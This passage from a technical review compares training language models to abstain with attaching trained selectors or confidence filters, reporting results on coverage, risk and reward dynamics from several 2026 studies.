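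*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can drive coverage towards zero. Suppose a model answers a question with probability a and otherwise abstains. The training signal that changes this choice is proportional to a(1 − a), which falls from 0.25 at a = 0.5 to about 0.001 at a = 0.001. If the training data contain many hard questions, the penalties for errors push a down. The model uses the same weights for every question, so a falls for easy questions too. Once a is near zero, the signal that would teach the model to answer easy questions again has almost vanished. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but the same factor weakens its effect too.

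Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the option to abstain, on a mixture of easy and hard questions chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering an easy question fell from 1.000 to below 0.01, although the model still got 94–97% of these questions right when the researchers made it answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability fell as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

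TruthRL's success is consistent with this result, because the collapse happens only when answering every question loses points on average. With documents in the prompt, Llama gave slightly more correct answers than wrong ones on CRAG before training, so it would have gained points by answering every question.

Some training methods also weaken the effect of the penalty for errors by dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If four of five responses are abstentions and the fifth is wrong, the wrong answer's normalized reward is −2 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. When a model rarely answers, training therefore pushes it towards a confidence threshold of 0.5, whatever the penalty.

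Che and colleagues propose training a model to answer every question and report its confidence, then applying a threshold to that confidence when the model is in use. This amounts to a filter with a trained score. The reward combines the Brier score with a bonus for correct answers, because the Brier score alone can reward bad answers. A model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected Brier score of 0.21 if it reports 30%, but it could get a perfect 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0%. With the combined reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. These tests took the confidence from a linear probe, so they don't show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

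### Training a separate selector

Terven and colleagues compared training Qwen3-14B to abstain with training a separate selector to score its answers. The selector is a copy of the model with a small set of added weights. It reads a question and a proposed answer, and its score is the difference between its logits for "True" and "False", as in P(True). They trained it on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, labelled by exact match, then calibrated it on 500 more questions.

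The table compares the selector with calibrated P(True) on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions, using the same answers for both.

| Threshold τ | Coverage, P(True) | Risk, P(True) | Coverage, selector | Risk, selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | 41% | 16.2% |
| 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| Both together | 20.2% | 23.0% | 30.9% | 14.5% |

The comparison at τ = 0.65 is the most informative because coverage was almost the same, and the selector's risk there was nearly 7 points lower. Most of the gain in coverage came at 0.85, where P(True) released almost no answers. The selector also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.852 against 0.779.

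On NQ-Open, the selector answered 9.5% of questions and got 43.0% of those wrong. Its average score under the answer-or-abstain rule was −0.012, better than P(True)'s −0.031 but worse than the 0 for always abstaining. Some of the apparent errors were grading mistakes. In a review of 75 responses from this dataset, 19 that exact match had marked wrong were correct. Correcting the reviewed labels raised the selector's score to −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.006, so it remains unclear whether using the selector on this dataset is better than always abstaining.

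The results for reinforcement learning were inconclusive. Terven and colleagues trained four versions three times each, varying how many responses they compared, how many thresholds they used for each question, and whether the reward depended on the threshold. None of these changes helped consistently. The best version answered 27.6% of TriviaQA questions with a risk of 22.1%. This was far better than stating the threshold in the untrained model's prompt, which gave 79.4% coverage and a risk of 42.9%. It was worse than the selector on both coverage and risk.

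This doesn't show that selectors are better in general, because each reinforcement-learning run used only 504 questions. The runs may also have had too few groups that mixed answers and abstentions for the model to learn from. If all eight responses to a question are answers, raising τ from 0.60 to 0.90 lowers every reward by 0.30. The differences between the rewards stay the same, so the model learns nothing from that group about the higher penalty for errors.

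### The case for training a model to abstain

Comparisons of risk leave out a practical advantage of abstention training. The trained model abstains within its response, so it needs neither extra samples nor access to activations. This is useful when a developer releases a model to the public and can't count on every user to add a filter, because users without one still get a model trained to abstain.

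Better training methods may also reduce the problems with coverage. Zeng and colleagues found that a fixed reward for abstaining can leave a model abstaining too little or too much. Qwen3-8B, which solved most of their maths problems, hardly learned to abstain. Llama 3.1 8B solved few of them, and it abstained on everything when an abstention earned at least half as much as a correct answer. UCPO raises the reward for abstaining when errors are common and lowers it when the model already abstains often. On general multiple-choice tests, UCPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the questions the model answered from 71.9% to 79.7%, compared with 77.0% for the best fixed reward. Llama's accuracy rose from 43.9% to 58.6%, compared with 56.6% for the best fixed reward.

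Those gains come partly from answering fewer questions, and the study didn't compare UCPO with a filter at the same coverage. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison and found much weaker results for UCPO. On PopQA with Qwen3-8B, 72% of UCPO's answers were wrong, compared with 52% for a semantic entropy filter on the model without UCPO training.

In *SelectLLM*, Mao, Durand and colleagues (2026) build selective prediction into fine-tuning instead of filtering outputs after generation. They report significantly better results than standard baselines on trivia, common-sense and medical questions.

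An operator can also put a filter on a model that has learned to abstain. Zhang and colleagues tried this by adding a probe to the TruthRL version of Qwen3-8B. On TriviaQA, the combination did about as well as TAPS. On NQ and PopQA, it was sometimes better at low coverage, but TAPS was better near TruthRL's coverage. The combination can't answer more questions than TruthRL, because the filter has no answer to release when the model abstains. It is therefore most promising for an operator who wants a low error rate and can accept answering few questions.
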